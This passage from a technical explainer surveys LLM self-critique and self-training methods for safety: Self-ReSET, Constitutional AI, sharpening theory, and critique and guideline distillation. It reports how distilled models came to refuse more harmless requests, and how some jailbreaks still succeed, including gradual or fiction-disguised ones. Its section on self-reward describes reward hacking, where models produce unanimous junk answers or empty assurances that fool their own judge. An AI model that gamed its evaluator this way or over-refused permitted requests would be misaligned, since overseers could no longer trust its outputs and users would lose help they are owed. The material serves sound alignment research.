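| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
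| AIME 2024, mathematics | 60.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |

Practicing recovery made the model 12 to 15 points more resistant to attacks, but it also answered slightly fewer harmless requests. The training worked much less well when an attacker supplied reasoning that introduced the harmful aim gradually. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 resisted 23.5% and 37% of those attacks after Self-ReSET, up from none. The finished model corrects itself without help, but Self-ReSET is not self-alignment because the model learned when to correct itself from the guard model.

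Training can also target the weakness Liu's group found, where a model corrects a biased answer without recognising the bias. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reply that proposes donating a boat so that immigrants can go home. The reply contains no offensive words, so a model that looks for them would miss the problem. The researchers finetune small models to identify the actions a reply implies, their consequences and the moral norms they break, and then to use this analysis to revise the reply. They report better corrections on kinds of text the models had not been trained on.

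### A small trained model beside a frozen one

Someone who can't afford to train a large model can train a small one to help it. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, pair a frozen model with a much smaller safety expert from the same family. Before answering, the frozen model rates the request from 0 to 10 for severity, for how directly someone could act on the answer, for signs of evasion and for whether it targets someone. If $S$ is the severity and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two highest of the other three ratings, the risk is

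$$r = \max\left(S,\; \frac{S}{2} + \frac{P_1+P_2}{4}\right).$$

A request with a severity of 4 and two other ratings of 8 has a risk of 6. The system gives the expert a weight $\alpha$ of 0.9 if the risk is above 5 and 0.1 if it isn't. While generating the answer, it tracks how much the two models disagree about the next token. When enough disagreement has built up, it moves the frozen model's probabilities a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the expert's. If the frozen model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the expert gives it 0.1, the new probability is 0.17 for a risky request and 0.73 for an ordinary one.

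Shen and colleagues found that methods relying only on a model's reflection did poorly on weakly aligned models such as Vicuna, because those models judged risk unreliably. The expert helps with this, but the frozen model still sets the expert's weight, so the expert adds little protection when the frozen model wrongly rates a request as harmless.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

The methods so far use training to improve a model's self-correction. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, instead turns a model's critiques into training data. Its "constitution" is a list of written principles, about 16 of them according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes two stages.

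1. Answer. An assistant trained only to be helpful responds to requests designed to draw out harmful answers.
2. Critique. The same assistant criticises its answer according to a principle picked at random from the list.
3. Revise. It rewrites the answer in light of the critique, and can repeat both steps with other principles.
4. Finetune. The developers train a pretrained model to give the final revisions directly.
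5. Label. A model judges which answers follow the principles better, which produces preference data on harmlessness. The developers add human preference data on helpfulness.
6. Reinforce. They train a preference model on the combined data and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

Steps 1 to 3 are the critique-and-revision loop described earlier, and step 4 stores its results in the weights through finetuning. The finetuning also shortens the reinforcement learning, because the model's answers start out closer to the desired ones. More rounds of revision made the answers more harmless but slightly less helpful, and critique followed by revision worked better than revision alone.

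Human raters judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained with ordinary RLHF, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). But humans still wrote the principles and supplied the helpfulness labels, and the assistant that wrote the critiques had already been trained with RLHF. So the results show that AI feedback can replace human labels for harmlessness, but not that a base model can align itself.

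The same overview describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. Random mistakes by human labellers partly cancel out over many labels. If an AI judge misreads a principle, it does so every time, and the model learns the same misreading in training. The overview also reports evidence that many of the gains from AI feedback came from using a critic much stronger than the model being trained. Those gains come from a better model teaching a weaker one, so they are weak evidence of what a model can learn from itself.

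### What a model gains by training on its own judgements

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve by training on its own output, even though no new information enters, because the gain is in computation. A model may be able to recognise a good answer that it seldom produces. Search can find such answers, but it takes a lot of computation each time. Training amortises the search by doing that computation once and making such answers the model's ordinary output. Huang and colleagues call the result a sharpened model.

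Their theory uses a very simple self-evaluation, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. That number is easy to compute for any given answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability can be extremely hard. Putting this score into the RLHF formula gives a target of

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta},$$

which is the power distribution that Karan and Du sample from without training. Their best setting, a power of 4, corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$.

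Training doesn't have to reach this target fully. If the best answer has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must too, because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model that always picks the most probable token will then write that answer without any search.

### When finetuning is enough

The simplest way to sharpen a model is to run best-of-N on many prompts and finetune on the selected answers. The number of samples needed depends on coverage, measured by $C$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the best answer. To succeed on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, finetuning needs roughly $C/\epsilon$ samples per prompt, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $C = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that takes a fixed number of samples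 per prompt can use far fewer in total. Adjusting the number of samples to each prompt's difficulty does reduce the total.

Finetuning is therefore a good choice when the frozen model gives good answers reasonably often. When the model almost never does, reinforcement learning may do better, but only if it explores. Running DPO on a fixed set of the frozen model's answers still depends on coverage, because the set is unlikely to include good answers that the model rarely writes. The XPO algorithm instead adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers as the model changes. If lessons from some answers carry over to others, XPO can reach answers that ordinary sampling would almost never find. In one simplified class of models, the number of samples that finetuning needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, while exploration needs only a polynomial number.

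This advantage holds only if the best answer is clearly more probable than the runner-up and the algorithm can score any answer it tries. The example also uses models far simpler than a transformer. The theorem gives a reason to try exploration when coverage is poor, but it doesn't estimate how much exploration would help a real language model.

Huang and colleagues tested the finetuning approach by drawing 50 answers per prompt and training on the most probable one. They then compared a single answer per prompt from the trained models with the answer the original model gave by taking its most probable token at each step.

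| Model and test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MATH | +19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, ProntoQA (logic) | +12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +8.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, GSM8K | +1.8% |

The figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose combinations of model and test where best-of-50 had already worked well and reported the best version saved during training. The result for Mistral also varied widely between runs. Still, training captured some of the benefit of search. Whether it would do the same for safety depends on the score, and Pathmanathan and Huang's results suggest that training on a model's most probable answers could make it less safe.

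### Distilling critiques and rules

Written critiques can also be the source of improvement. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise the answers of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Revising its answers in response to the critiques raised Phi-4's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1% without changing its weights. The critiques also widened the range of good answers. At least one of eight revised answers was right for 88.1% of prompts, compared with 77.8% for 16 unrevised answers.

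The team then trained Phi-4 to work without the critic. The same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes the critique. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. After each round, the improved student writes new answers for the critic to comment on.

Bad critiques can do harm, so the team kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. But a developer may have no way to check correctness for questions of safety or taste. Progress was also unsteady on hard science questions, where the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round.

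Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, distil a rule instead of individual critiques. The model sees a few labelled examples of a new kind of attack, along with harmless requests that look similar, and writes a guideline for telling them apart. It tests the guideline on more examples, revises it after mistakes and keeps the version it scores highest. In five of six settings, that version was also the best on new prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. A user can put the guideline in the prompt or finetune the model on the answers it gives with the guideline present.

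Both studies measured the same model with the help in its prompt and after distillation. Wang and colleagues' score averages the share of harmful requests handled safely and the share of harmless requests answered.

| Model and test | Original | Help in the prompt | After distillation | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 68.7 | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 72.6 | 96.0 | 86.7 | 60% |
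| Qwen3-14B, WildJailbreak | 74.3 | 94.3 | 87.6 | 67% |

Distillation kept about two-thirds of the improvement in each case. The match is partly luck, since the studies differ in almost every detail and the Phi-4 figure is the best of several measurements taken during training. For the Qwen models, most of the loss came from refusing harmless requests. The 8B model answered 96% of them with the guideline in its prompt but 83% after distillation. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the distilled 8B model still succeeded more than half the time.

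The quality of the guideline mattered. The 4B model scored 77.6 with its own guideline and 92.8 with the one written by the 8B model. The 4B model's guideline included an instruction to respond as usual to clearly fictional requests, but harmful requests are often disguised as fiction.

Storing the improvement in an optimised prompt is a useful compromise between searching on every question and changing the model's weights. Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization, which Singla and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this. The model has to process some extra text each time, but a developer can inspect the prompt and replace it within minutes.

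### When the model's own reward misleads it

The methods above mostly select good examples and train on them for a limited time. Reinforcement learning keeps optimising the model against its own judgement, and over-optimisation can then destroy what the model has gained.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using agreement among its own answers as the reward. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward if its final answer matched the most common one. Without an answer key, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition mathematics. On two of three training sets, it matched reinforcement learning with true answers.

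On the third set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because the solutions to each problem all agree. Taking a majority vote among a frozen model's answers can't cause this collapse, but training on the vote can, because it rewards the model for giving unanimous answers.

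Asking the model for a verdict leads to the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model answered "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and to repeat its final answer many times.

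Accuracy still collapsed when Rentschler and Roberts averaged the model's verdicts with those of three frozen models from other families, because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Freezing the judge isn't a sufficient defence either, since accuracy also declined under two of the frozen judges they tried individually.

Giving the judge a small share of the correct answers helped far more. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw the answers to 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it saw 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these problems anchor how the judge assesses correctness. The form of the reward may also contribute. A judge that mistakes a wrong solution for a correct one might say "Yes" with a probability of 0.9, for a reward of −0.1. If the same judge can see the correct answer, that probability might be 0.001, for a reward of −6.9.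 One labelled problem could then influence training as much as dozens of unlabelled ones. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it covered only problems with numerical answers.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small labelled set to find when performance peaks. This preserves the gains but leaves the incentive in place. Both remedies need some true labels, although far fewer than ordinary training does.

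### Choosing between critique, distillation and both

A developer can decide how to use self-critique and training based mainly on how accurately the model judges its own answers, how many answers it will give, and how often the rules change.

1. **Measure the judge.** Collect a few hundred typical prompts, have the model answer them, and label the answers by hand. Then have the model judge the same answers in the format it will use in service, and find $t$ and $f$, the shares of good and bad answers it accepts. If $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 30%, filtering can raise a model from 70% good answers to 87.5%. If $f$ is 80%, it reaches only 72%. In that case neither critique nor distillation is worth much, and the developer should look for an outside judge, train a better one or use human labels.
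2. **Try the cheap version.** Put the rules in the first prompt and see how much improvement remains for critique to add. If a good prompt achieves nearly the same result, use the prompt.
3. **Count the answers between rule changes.** By the break-even formula, critique at inference time is cheaper if the model will give fewer than $T/(k-1)$ answers before the rules change. Here the training cost $T$ includes making the data for distillation, and drawing 50 answers to each of 3,000 prompts already costs as much as 150,000 ordinary answers.
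4. **Check what distillation keeps.** Test the distilled model on new prompts, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. If it has lost too much of the gain, keep critique for the requests where mistakes matter most.
5. **Limit self-training.** Start with one round of finetuning on filtered answers. Move to reinforcement learning only if good answers are too rare for that to work, include some problems with true labels, and stop when accuracy on a separate labelled set stops rising.

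In the earlier example of a service that gives 10,000 answers a day, training paid for itself within 34 days. If distillation costs as much as that training, and critique again quadruples the cost of each answer, the service should use critique when the rules change every week and distil when they change once a year. Using critique on the riskiest tenth of requests after distillation raises the average cost of an answer by 30% and delays the break-even point by about four days.

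Combining self-critique and training also suits a service whose rules change at different rates. The developer can train the model on lasting rules, such as refusing to help build weapons, and put temporary ones in the critique prompt. After distillation, the developer should measure the judge's accuracy again, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones the judge missed when selecting the training data, and the training may have changed the judge too.
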